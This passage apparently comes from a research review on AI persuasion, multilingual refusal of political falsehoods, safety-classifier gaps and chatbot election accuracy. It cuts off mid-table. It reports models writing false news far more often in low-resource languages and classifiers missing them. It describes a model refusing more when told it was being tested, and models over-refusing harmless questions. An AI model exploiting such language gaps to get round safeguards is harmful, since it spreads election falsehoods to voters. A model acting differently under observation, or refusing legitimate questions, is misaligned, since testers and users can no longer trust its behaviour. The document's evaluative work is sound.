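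The better evidence of persuasion is that people were more likely to switch when the chatbot had disagreed with them than when it had agreed. Careless clicking would be unlikely to produce that difference. The pattern was clearer among people who talked with the chatbot than among those who only read its paragraphs. So the conversations probably changed some minds, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

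The evidence that the chatbot matched humans is also weak. In two smaller trials that Havin and Kleinman ran beforehand, the order was reversed, with participants changing 23.6% of their answers after talking to the chatbot and 21% after talking to a human. With 50 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and a real difference of this size could easily go undetected.

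### What was different about India?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who compared chatbot conversations with one-sided information cards, noted that earlier persuasion research had relied mainly on American and British samples, and added 2,762 participants in India. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which could give the impression that AI persuasion works differently there.

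However, these comparisons pool everyone in a country, including those who only read the cards. Suppose 50% of Indians and 30% of Britons sign a petition, whether they read cards or talked to a chatbot. The two countries would differ significantly even though the chatbot had no advantage over the cards in either. Testing whether AI persuades Indians more would require calculating that advantage separately for each country, but Akbulut and colleagues calculated it for all three countries combined.

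The differences between countries were also mixed. On policy and health questions, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment, but fewer of them became more convinced of their original belief. These differences could just as easily reflect how people in different countries respond to surveys or small sums of money as how they respond to AI.

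Language is an unlikely explanation in any case. The materials Akbulut and colleagues reproduce are in English for all three countries, including those on Indian farm subsidies, so the Indian participants probably took part in English. If they did, the study compares countries but doesn't test persuasion in Hindi or Tamil.

The combined results confirm that conversation can change more minds than reading. On public policy, 31% of people whose cards argued against their initial view changed sides, compared with 46% of those who talked to a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate.

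### Fundraising in English and Spanish

The study here that comes closest to directly comparing languages is about charity, not politics. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked people to write one advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund in English and one in Spanish with the help of an AI writing assistant, and varied which language came first. Other people then read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity.

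Donations hardly varied whether a human, an AI model or both together had written the text. This fits the Polish result but is weak evidence about persuasion, because donors may have decided how much to give before reading anything. If an advertisement doesn't affect donations in English, it can't be used to test whether AI is less persuasive in Spanish. Spanish is also one of the best-resourced languages after English, so the result may not hold for languages with fewer resources.

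Writers who started with the Spanish assistant made less use of the English one afterwards, apparently because the weaker Spanish tool had lowered their expectations. This matters more for smaller languages. A local campaigner who once got clumsy text in Icelandic may likewise stop using AI for a while, even after the models improve. That would slow ordinary campaigns more than a determined influence operation.

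Readers couldn't reliably tell whether a human or an AI model had written an advertisement, but their beliefs about who wrote it could still affect how much they gave. Spanish-speaking women who thought they were reading AI text gave substantially less. In other groups the drop was small and not statistically significant. So awkward phrasing could weaken even a clear argument if it makes readers suspect that AI wrote it. But Biswas and colleagues didn't test this with political messages, and Havin and Kleinman's participants changed answers even though they knew they were talking to a bot.

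### What does a model need in order to persuade?

The experiments suggest that persuasion depends more on supplying many relevant claims than on wit or familiarity with local speech, so weaker language skills may not be a serious handicap.

Lin and colleagues tested how much facts matter by telling some of the chatbots not to use them. The effect on candidate preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and by 78%, from 9.9 to 2.2, in Poland. These drops somewhat overstate the role of facts, because the same instructions also ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking and reasoned argument in general. The chatbots given them mostly used metaphors instead. One in Canada compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a gardener.

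Personalisation mattered much less. In Poland, a chatbot that ignored what people had said about themselves was only 1.6 points less effective than the standard version, a difference that could be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in American experiments that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. An outsider targeting a small country might therefore not need detailed data on its voters.

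AI models don't seem to need emotional pressure to change minds. Akbulut and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. It used them in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the version without such instructions, but it was not significantly more effective on public policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views. This is relevant to language because making someone feel guilty probably requires a better command of tone than listing statistics does.

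The largest body of evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations on 707 political issues. According to Vargiu and Nai's summary, the models that included the most information in their answers were the most persuasive but also made the most errors. When the team combined every technique that increased persuasion, the models shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and 26 points among people who had initially disagreed, but their answers became less accurate.

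In smaller languages, models can use facts that they learned in English, but they have few about purely local matters. Still, false claims can persuade. One of the referees remarked that accuracy didn't correlate with persuasive success in Lin and colleagues' American data. A model that has no information about a local politician can make up a claim, which will persuade readers unless they know it is false or somebody corrects it in time.

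Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by only about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model. At that rate, a propagandist using a model with a hundredth of the computing power would lose about 3 points. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more and made some models up to 50% more effective. This could give models an advantage in widely spoken languages if the training requires example conversations in the voters' own language, but a model might also learn to persuade in English and use that skill in other languages.

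An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which looked at single messages instead of conversations, helps explain why model size matters. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Small models sometimes failed at that, but those that managed it persuaded nearly as well as large ones.

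If this holds across languages, a model should need a certain level of language ability to persuade people, but better grammar beyond that level should add little. A model below that level rambles or misses the point and persuades nobody. Current leading models are well above it in Polish and probably also in Czech, Albanian and Icelandic. The choice of model would matter most in a language such as Khmer, which some models handle well and others hardly at all.

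The Canadian results are consistent with this. GPT, DeepSeek and Llama can all write coherent English, and Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in how persuasive they were. But the uncertainty intervals were wide, and a proper test would require the same comparison in a language that some of the models write badly.

### An experiment that would isolate language

To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to recruit people who all speak the same two languages and randomly choose which one the chatbot uses with each person. Fiji would be a good place for this study because many Fijians speak both Fijian and English, and leading models still translate Fijian poorly.

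Each participant would discuss the same local policy question, preferably one on which few people have strong views. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of two languages and to a chatbot that argued either for or against the policy, which gives four groups. The gap in support between the "for" and "against" groups measures persuasion in each language. If the gap were 10 points in English and 6 in Fijian, the chatbot would have been 4 points less persuasive in Fijian.

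That wouldn't show that the model's Fijian was the cause. People might think about politics differently in their first language, or trust an argument more when they hear it in the language they speak at home. To check, the researchers could have skilled human writers argue the same case in both languages. If only the chatbot did worse in Fijian, the cause would be the model. If the human writers also did worse, the cause would be the readers or the setting. The researchers could also ask participants whether the chatbot sounded like a native speaker.

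The results would apply best to bilinguals, because no experiment can assign people to a conversation in a language they don't understand. People who speak only the smaller language may be the voters to worry about most. They may be older or more rural, and they have fewer other sources to check a claim against.

The software is not much of an obstacle, because one of Lin and colleagues' Polish prompts already had a blank for the language of the conversation. Finding enough participants would be harder. If answers varied as much as they did in Canada, an experiment would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two languages, and about 10,000 for a 2-point difference. The larger experiment would require recruiting nearly 3% of all Fijian speakers.

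## Do models refuse to write political falsehoods equally in every language?

Models do not refuse equally in every language. When two older models were asked to write false news articles in eight languages, they refused more often in English than in most of the others, but they wrote most of the articles even in English. Some newer models still refuse much less in smaller languages, while others refuse more, so the amount of training text in a language is a poor guide to how well refusals protect its speakers.

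### A test built from real false claims

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlobalLies, a dataset of 440 requests for articles, each based on a false claim that spread in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon or the Arab countries. For each region, a team member from that region searched fact-checking sites for 50 to 60 potentially harmful claims and turned each one into a request. The team then translated the requests by hand so that the full set exists in English, Arabic, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu.

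GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, answered every request in every language. Native speakers then marked whether the model had written the article or refused. This was usually obvious, and annotators agreed on 97% of an initial sample of 100 responses.

Llama's compliance was lowest for American claims in English, and even there it wrote 68% of the articles. In Nepali it wrote more than 97% for every region. The same claims could get very different treatment depending on the language:

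- For Nigerian claims, Llama complied 69% of the time in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali.
- For Cameroonian claims, GPT-4o complied 77% of the time in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

French has far more training text than Urdu or Nepali, so even a high-resource language doesn't necessarily get the protection that English does. Igbo has the least digital text of the eight languages, yet GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in the other low-resource languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may tend to refuse when it only half understands a request. If so, this protection could disappear as models get better at Igbo.

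### Does the country in the claim matter?

Both models were more cautious about the United States than about other regions, although in English Llama complied with Nigerian claims almost exactly as often as with American ones. The American claims were different from the Nepali ones, and may have been easier to recognise as false.

To compare countries more fairly, the team replaced the names in each claim. For example, they turned a false report that women may not drive in a certain city into a template that could name a city from any of 195 countries. They gave Llama about 84,000 of these requests in each language and also used Llama to judge whether it had complied.

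In English, Llama wrote 65.6% of the requested articles about the United States, 65.9% about the United Kingdom and 65.2% about Australia. It wrote 82.0% for Yemen, 82.1% for São Tomé and Príncipe and 83.3% for Eswatini. Country size doesn't explain this pattern, since Australia and São Tomé and Príncipe are both smaller democracies at opposite ends of the range.

Compliance was higher for countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation was -0.35 in English, so development statistically accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries. The team's regression predicts a compliance rate only about 4 percentage points higher for a country that scores 0.5 than for one that scores 0.95. The correlation was somewhat stronger in French (-0.42) and was not significant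 in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

Part of the difference between countries may come from how plausible a claim sounds. A report that women are banned from driving is absurd for Sydney, but a model with little information about Yemen might treat it as plausible for a city there. In that case, the problem would be Llama's lack of facts about Yemen rather than a lower standard for it. The effect on Yemenis is the same, but the remedy would be different.

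### Named politicians get more protection in English

The table shows the percentage of requests Llama complied with in the large run for each kind of claim, averaged over all countries.

| Language | Claims about a country | Claims about a political figure | Claims about another public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.4 | 57.5 | 40.7 |
| French | 70.3 | 48.5 | 36.9 |
| Farsi | 61.6 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
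| Urdu | 73.9 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Igbo | 75.9 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
| Arabic | 80.2 | 71.9 | 69.4 |
| Nepali | 81.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Turkish | 90.1 | 83.6 | 82.8 |

In English and French, Llama was much more likely to refuse to write a false article about a named person than about a country. In the other six languages the difference was small. One plausible explanation is that Llama learned to avoid defaming people mainly from English examples, and that this carried over to French but much less to the other languages. This is probably the study's most important gap for elections, because so many campaign falsehoods are about candidates.

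The table is not a reliable ranking of the languages, because it conflicts with the human ratings. Native speakers found that Llama complied least in English, but the AI judge rated compliance lower in Farsi and French for claims about countries. The judge also put compliance in Nepali at around 80%, while native speakers put it above 97%. The requests differed between the two runs, but the judge's errors could explain much of the gap in Nepali. If Llama complied 97% of the time and the judge classified 85% of responses correctly, the judge would report a compliance rate of about 83%. Comparisons within one language are safer, because the judge's errors should affect each kind of claim in roughly the same way.

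### What do safety classifiers catch?

Khan and colleagues also ran their requests through three generations of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that can block a request before it reaches the model. The first two flagged very few requests as unsafe. The third flagged far more, mainly because Meta had added defamation to its list of harms.

The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate of how many false articles about countries someone would get by sending 100 requests to Llama 3.3 with Llama Guard 3 screening the requests first. In English, the classifier would block about 43 requests, and Llama would comply with 77.4% of the remaining 57, producing about 44 articles.

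| Language | Flagged by Llama Guard 2 (%) | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 (%) | Articles per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 10.2 | 50.3 | 37 |
| Farsi | 4.7 | 31.9 | 42 |
| Arabic | 5.0 | 46.7 | 43 |
| English | 6.1 | 42.6 | 44 |
| French | 8.3 | 37.8 | 44 |
| Nepali | 4.0 | 42.2 | 47 |
| Turkish | 7.6 | 33.8 | 60 |
| Igbo | 2.4 | 9.1 | 69 |

The calculation assumes that the classifier and the model make their decisions independently. If they tend to catch the same requests, more articles would get through in every language.

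Igbo has the worst result because Llama Guard 3 flagged hardly any requests in it. But languages with fewer resources don't always have lower rates, since the classifier flagged more requests in Urdu than in English, and about as many in Nepali as in English. A high rate also doesn't prove that the classifier works well. Khan and colleagues tested it only on false claims, so it may flag half of all Urdu requests about politics, whether the claims are true or false.

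Many false claims also fall outside the categories that classifiers are built to detect. For example, the claim that the number of full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration could easily influence a voter, but it defames nobody and doesn't mention voting, so it doesn't clearly fit any of Llama Guard 3's categories. Even when the team gave Google's ShieldGemma an explicit rule against misinformation, it flagged 6% of requests in English and none in Igbo.

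### Why government testers found a smaller gap

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere reached a milder conclusion. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They measured how often responses were relevant and didn't enable harm. The averages were 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English.

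The two findings are compatible because the institutes didn't test political requests. Their five categories were violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A question about how to launder money is suspicious in any language, but a request for an article about a minister's speech looks normal unless the model has information showing that the minister never gave it. Refusing political falsehoods therefore takes local knowledge as well as safety training, and local knowledge is what models are most likely to lack in a small country.

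The measurements also differed because the institutes mixed harmless requests in with the harmful ones, which narrows the gap between languages if a model handles the harmless ones well in all of them. The choice of model also matters a great deal. In Kiswahili, the two models' results were far apart in most categories, by up to 31 percentage points.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8% below the best language's for one model and about 14% below for the other. The English responses often gave a warning and then supplied the information anyway.

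### How far can translated prompts and AI judges be trusted?

The joint exercise also helps check the methods behind most of this research. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and concluded that literal translation isn't enough. A prompt that is harmful in one country can be harmless in another. For example, one request involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewers worked. Machine translation into Cantonese also needed heavy editing because it kept slipping into Mandarin.

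Mistakes like these can distort the results. A model may give a useless answer to a garbled request, which might count as a failure to refuse, or the request may lose a harmful detail and leave the model nothing to refuse. Khan and colleagues' requests are more reliable in this respect because the team collected the claims locally and translated them by hand. Outside native speakers also checked samples of the inserted names and rated 96% to nearly 100% of them correct.

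Relying on AI judges is a bigger problem. Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge's labels with those of human annotators, and the two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. These errors are about as large as the gaps between languages that the study was meant to measure, so its main figures use the human labels. The judge erred most often on responses that opened with a disclaimer and then gave harmful help, which it tended to accept as safe. An AI judge can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and the Japanese figure shows that this problem isn't limited to languages with little training text.

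An AI judge has an easier task with political falsehoods, because it only has to decide whether the model wrote the article. As a judge, Llama still disagreed with Khan and colleagues' annotators about 10% of the time, and it did noticeably worse in Igbo. A gap of a few points between languages in an AI-judged test is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them differently. A gap of 30 points is more likely to be real, especially if native speakers have checked a sample.

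### In Somali, most failures were gibberish

A low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that a model is writing propaganda, because it may barely be able to write the language. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, covering seven kinds of harm, including misinformation and hate speech. The models refused 83 to 100 of the requests in English and 5 to 60 in Somali, but most of this drop did not come from models complying with the requests.

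| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

"Unclear" responses were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Across the four models, compliant responses rose only from 21 in English to 30 in Somali. Dahir examined those 30 and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all written by Gemma.

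The models also did badly on harmless requests. Dahir gave them 50, and Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, while none of the other three exceeded 2%. The small models therefore had a serious problem with Somali itself, which makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in refusals is a safety problem.

Of the four models, Gemma was the best at Somali and refused the most, but it was also the only one that wrote usable harmful text. Other models may show the same pattern as they improve. Better language skills probably help a model understand that it should refuse, but they also make each failure more dangerous. Whether Somali speakers end up safer depends on which effect grows faster.

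The gap was smallest for misinformation, at 53 percentage points, compared with 80 for privacy. Dahir had only 15 requests about misinformation, so the 53-point figure is rough. The overall gap may also be somewhat inflated, because the English requests came from well-known safety tests that the models may have seen in training, while the Somali versions were new.

### The opposite failure: refusing harmless questions

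A model that handles a language poorly may also refuse legitimate requests in it. This can deprive local journalists and fact-checkers of a useful tool, while doing little to stop propagandists who have other tools.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. They wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, including 125 harmless ones for comparison. Across all models and languages, the refusal rate for harmless prompts was roughly 4 to 9%, but in the worst case, a small model from Mistral refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi.

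It isn't clear how often this affects ordinary political questions. The harmless prompts were general questions, such as one about the capital of Kerala. Models often refused prompts in the separate political manipulation category, but those prompts contained misinformation or incitement, so refusing was frequently the right response. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that models were most cautious about politics and religion, so models may plausibly turn away legitimate political questions too. The study did not measure this directly.

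In the study, responses to the same prompt received the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time. A fairly small amount of inconsistency could produce this figure. If each of twelve translations independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would get it only about 12% of the time. Some of the inconsistency also came from GPT-4o, which assigned the labels and agreed only moderately with human annotators (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

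Wrongful refusals don't simply depend on how much data is available in a language either. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would rewrite hateful sentences without the hate, a task they should accept. Of the five languages other than English, Spanish had the highest refusal rates, above 40% for one model, and Chinese had the lowest. But each language's sentences came from a different dataset, so some sets may just have been more offensive than others.

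Differences in refusal between languages seem to be shrinking in newer models, at least outside politics. In *HealMed*'s test of harmless medical questions, GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, which together accounted for nearly all its refusals. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Do newer models still have a gap?

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, so their compliance rates don't describe today's leading models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) has results for two somewhat newer open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, in English and five Indian languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused. For the last column, Qwen3 was told explicitly that it was being tested.

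| Language | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 32B, told it was a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.9 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Hindi | 79.9 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Bengali | 76.4 | 70.4 | 89.4 |
| Tamil | 74.9 | 64.8 | 88.4 |
| Telugu | 91.5 | 66.8 | 85.9 |
| Kannada | 93.0 | 63.8 | 88.9 |

Qwen3 shows the familiar pattern, with a refusal rate 17 points lower in Kannada than in English. Gemma 3 shows the reverse, with a rate 21 points higher in Kannada, so nobody can predict how often a model will refuse from the language alone. A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement, because a model that refused every request would score 100%.

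The last column shows that telling Qwen3 it was being tested shrank the gap between English and Kannada from 17 points to less than 3. A model that works out for itself that it is being tested might behave the same way, so safety tests in general could overstate how even a model's safeguards are across languages in ordinary use.

Leading commercial models appear to refuse most requests for help with influence operations. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. When the company tested whether its latest models would plan and run a whole influence campaign by themselves, the models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses on election integrity than Opus 4.8. But newer models don't always do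 better. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These overall rates can hide a language in which models refuse less often. A Latvian or Albanian election authority would need the refusal rate for its own language, preferably from requests about its own politicians.

### Models can register harm and still not refuse

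A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English either because it fails to recognize the harm or because it recognizes the harm but still doesn't refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked inside three small open-weight models to find out which was happening.

The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they weren't simply refusing at random.

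Each layer of a model represents a request as a long list of numbers. Using ten high-resource languages, the team compared the average list for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. They used the difference as a scale for scoring the harmfulness of any request, and applied the same scale to the other languages without adjusting it.

The scale still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In most of the 23 languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. In an invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 5. Harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 1 in English and -1 in Khmer. The model separates the two groups in both languages but reliably refuses harmful requests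 only in English.

To check that the score influences refusal, the researchers artificially raised it while the model was running. Refusals in low-resource languages went up, although this took a larger increase in the score than in high-resource ones. Qwen3's behaviour in Kannada also fits this explanation. A remark about testing was enough to bring its refusal rate close to the English level, so it must already have been able to recognise most of the harmful requests.

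This explanation probably covers only part of the problem with political falsehoods. Aziz and colleagues used obviously harmful requests, so the models could detect the harm without any information about the country. A request containing a plausible lie about a Nepali minister may show no sign of harm, in Nepali or in English. That would help explain why Khan and colleagues found high compliance for Nepal, Pakistan and Iran whichever language they used.

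### What repairs have researchers tested?

If a model's internal scores already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, getting it to refuse the harmful ones may be fairly easy. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on these scores and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, the system pushed the model towards refusing.

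This raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in the six languages from about 44% to 67%, and for harmless ones from about 10% to 13%. It slowed the models by about 2% or less. The gains were uneven, with Gemma 2's refusal rate rising from 86% to 97% in Swahili but Qwen 2.5's rising only from 4% to 32% in Amharic. In most of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly identified the request as harmful, but the model answered it anyway.

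The repair needs only 64 examples per language, so a university or an election authority could supply them. But only someone with access to a model's internal workings can apply it, which for commercial models means the developer. Anyone running an open-weight model can also leave it out.

Training a model in a language also seems to work, but only for that language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models preferred an answer that endorsed a user's opinion, however harmful or wrong, to one that disagreed or declined. The models chose between two ready-made answers, so poor writing couldn't affect the result as it did in Somali. All six endorsed opinions more often in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which are almost absent from safety training, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 to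 36 percentage points.

In the 14 languages of the middle group, which included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did about as well as in high-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training aimed at such languages. Sarvam-M's refusal rates in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* are similarly even, between 77% and 82% in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Yet Sarvam-M also had the 36-point increase in the languages that its developers hadn't covered. So good safeguards in Hindi are little evidence of good safeguards in Khmer, and a small country can't count on benefiting from work done for a larger neighbour.

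Neither repair gives a model facts it doesn't have. Khan and colleagues tried to supply them by having the system search the web before writing. It retrieved five documents and allowed the article only if they supported the claim, which reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%. The search often worked best in the language of the region the claim was about, but it remained inaccurate in Igbo, which has few web pages to search.

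The system also blocked many true stories, because it tended to treat a claim as false when it couldn't find confirmation. That may be tolerable in a country with hundreds of news sites, but in one with only a handful, the system wouldn't be able to tell a reporter with a genuine scoop about a mayor from someone who had made it up.

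## Do chatbots inform voters equally well in every language?

Chatbots don't inform voters equally well in every language. In June 2026, six widely used models answered questions about US election rules accurately and completely 71% of the time in English and 55% in Spanish. When a question contained a familiar false claim, though, they rejected it about as often in Spanish as in English. There is much less evidence for smaller languages, and most of it comes from studies with no English comparison.

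The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to win people over. Here, a voter asks an ordinary question and gets a bad answer that nobody may have intended. The answer can be bad in three ways:

- It contains a factual error, such as the wrong registration deadline.
- It has a slant, steering people towards or away from a party.
- It repeats a planted claim, which somebody put online in order to deceive.

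Scores that combine these faults are hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections from four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers must have failed for another reason.

### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

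A chatbot can rely on its training text, which ends at a cutoff date, or search the web for something newer. With web search available, it typically works like this:

1. It decides whether the question needs a search at all.
2. It writes search queries, which needn't be in the user's language.
3. It reads some of the pages it finds, except those that block AI crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically).
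4. It writes an answer from those pages and from what it learned in training.

Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A general chatbot uses whatever its search returns, but some election tools restrict the third step to chosen documents. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes one such tool, the German site Wahl.Chat, which answers questions using the parties' manifestos, although it also uses the search service Perplexity for current information.

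This makes the supply of open, reliable pages very important. Suppose forty news sites have covered a dispute over postal votes and one got it wrong. The chatbot will probably read a correct account too. If only three sites covered it and two block crawlers, the answer depends entirely on the third. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable material a data void. Small languages probably have more of them, and Khan and colleagues ran into this problem in Igbo during their web-search check on false articles. But data voids also occur in English, especially in the first hours after a new claim appears.

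### Voting rules in English and Spanish

The figures of 71% and 55% come from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism. The researchers asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search available. Analysts then compared the answers with official information.

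About two-thirds of the drop in Spanish came from incomplete answers. A chatbot might explain how to register but leave out the deadline, or fail to mention that a voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot. Outdated or wrong answers were also more common, at 18% in Spanish compared with 12% in English. When asked whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points below the English rate.

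Every model did worse in Spanish, but some dropped much more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. A Spanish speaker using GPT-5.5 got better answers than an English speaker using any of the four weakest models. Each model answered each question only once per language, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

One possible explanation is a shortage of Spanish sources, which de la Fuente suggested to Factchequeado, a Spanish-language fact-checking outlet, according to ISD. But the study found that models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. The models may also have answered some questions without searching. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. Literal translation caused further mistakes, such as confusing polling places with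 county election offices.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a smaller democracy. Spanish speakers in the United States ask about election rules published mostly in English, while Latvian speakers in Latvia ask about rules published in their own language. The closer comparison is a Russian speaker in Latvia, whose question a chatbot may have to answer from Latvian pages.

The models handled false claims much better. De la Fuente and colleagues asked 300 leading questions in each language about topics such as voting machines and non-citizens voting. The models rejected the false or misleading claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, and agreed with it 1% of the time in English and 2% in Spanish. An AI model graded these answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample.

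These were mostly well-known American controversies that journalists had debunked many times. The models did worse on vaguer claims. When asked about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots and handing them in) in North Carolina, five of the six failed to rebut the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for new or very local falsehoods, the kind a small country's voters would mostly ask about.

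Chatbots also did worse in Spanish before the 2024 election. Fortune (2024) reported a test by two news organisations in which more than half of the election answers in Spanish contained incorrect information, compared with 43% in English. The two studies used different questions and standards, so we can't tell from the lower error rates in 2026 how much chatbots have improved.

### World news in 14 languages

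The broadest comparison of languages is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, including Lithuania, Georgia, Finland and Norway, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Eighteen of the broadcasters translated the questions into their own languages. Journalists at the participating broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers.

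They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, because chatbots often gave no source or cited one that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and some answers had both. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of the next-worst assistant.

The EBU's conclusion that the problems affect every language seems right, but they may not affect every language equally. Each broadcaster graded its own set of answers, so a strict newsroom in Vilnius could make chatbots look worse in Lithuanian than they are. The BBC found significant problems in 37% of the answers it graded, which is below the overall figure, but its graders may have been more lenient or its website may be easier to search.

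The shared questions also covered subjects such as Donald Trump's tariffs and an earthquake in Myanmar. English sources cover these subjects extensively, and a model can translate what they say. A Lithuanian who asks why the US bombed Yemen therefore depends much less on Lithuanian sources than one who asks about a candidate for mayor. The test may have missed the questions where voters who use a small language are at the greatest disadvantage.

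The chatbots also rarely declined to answer, doing so for only 0.5% of questions, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. If a chatbot finds no reliable information in a language, declining would usually be better than guessing.

### Why did chatbots send left-wing Japanese voters to the Communists?

Slant is harder to measure than factual error because the question of whom to vote for has no official answer. To measure it, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, invented voters and changed their details one at a time. In the week up to Japan's general election on 8 February 2026, they sent 36,300 requests in Japanese to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each request, they told the model to search the web and choose one of eleven parties for the proportional vote, in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate.

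The imaginary voters were men and women from urban and rural parts of 11 regions. One in 25 expressed no political views. The others named one of 12 issues as the most important and took a left- or right-leaning position on it.

Voters' demographics had little effect on which party the models recommended. For instance, models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) to women 0.5 to 7 percentage points less often than to men. Political views had a much larger effect. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with a left-leaning position than to voters who expressed no view. Two of the five models were versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched the social network X.

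| Voter's position | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
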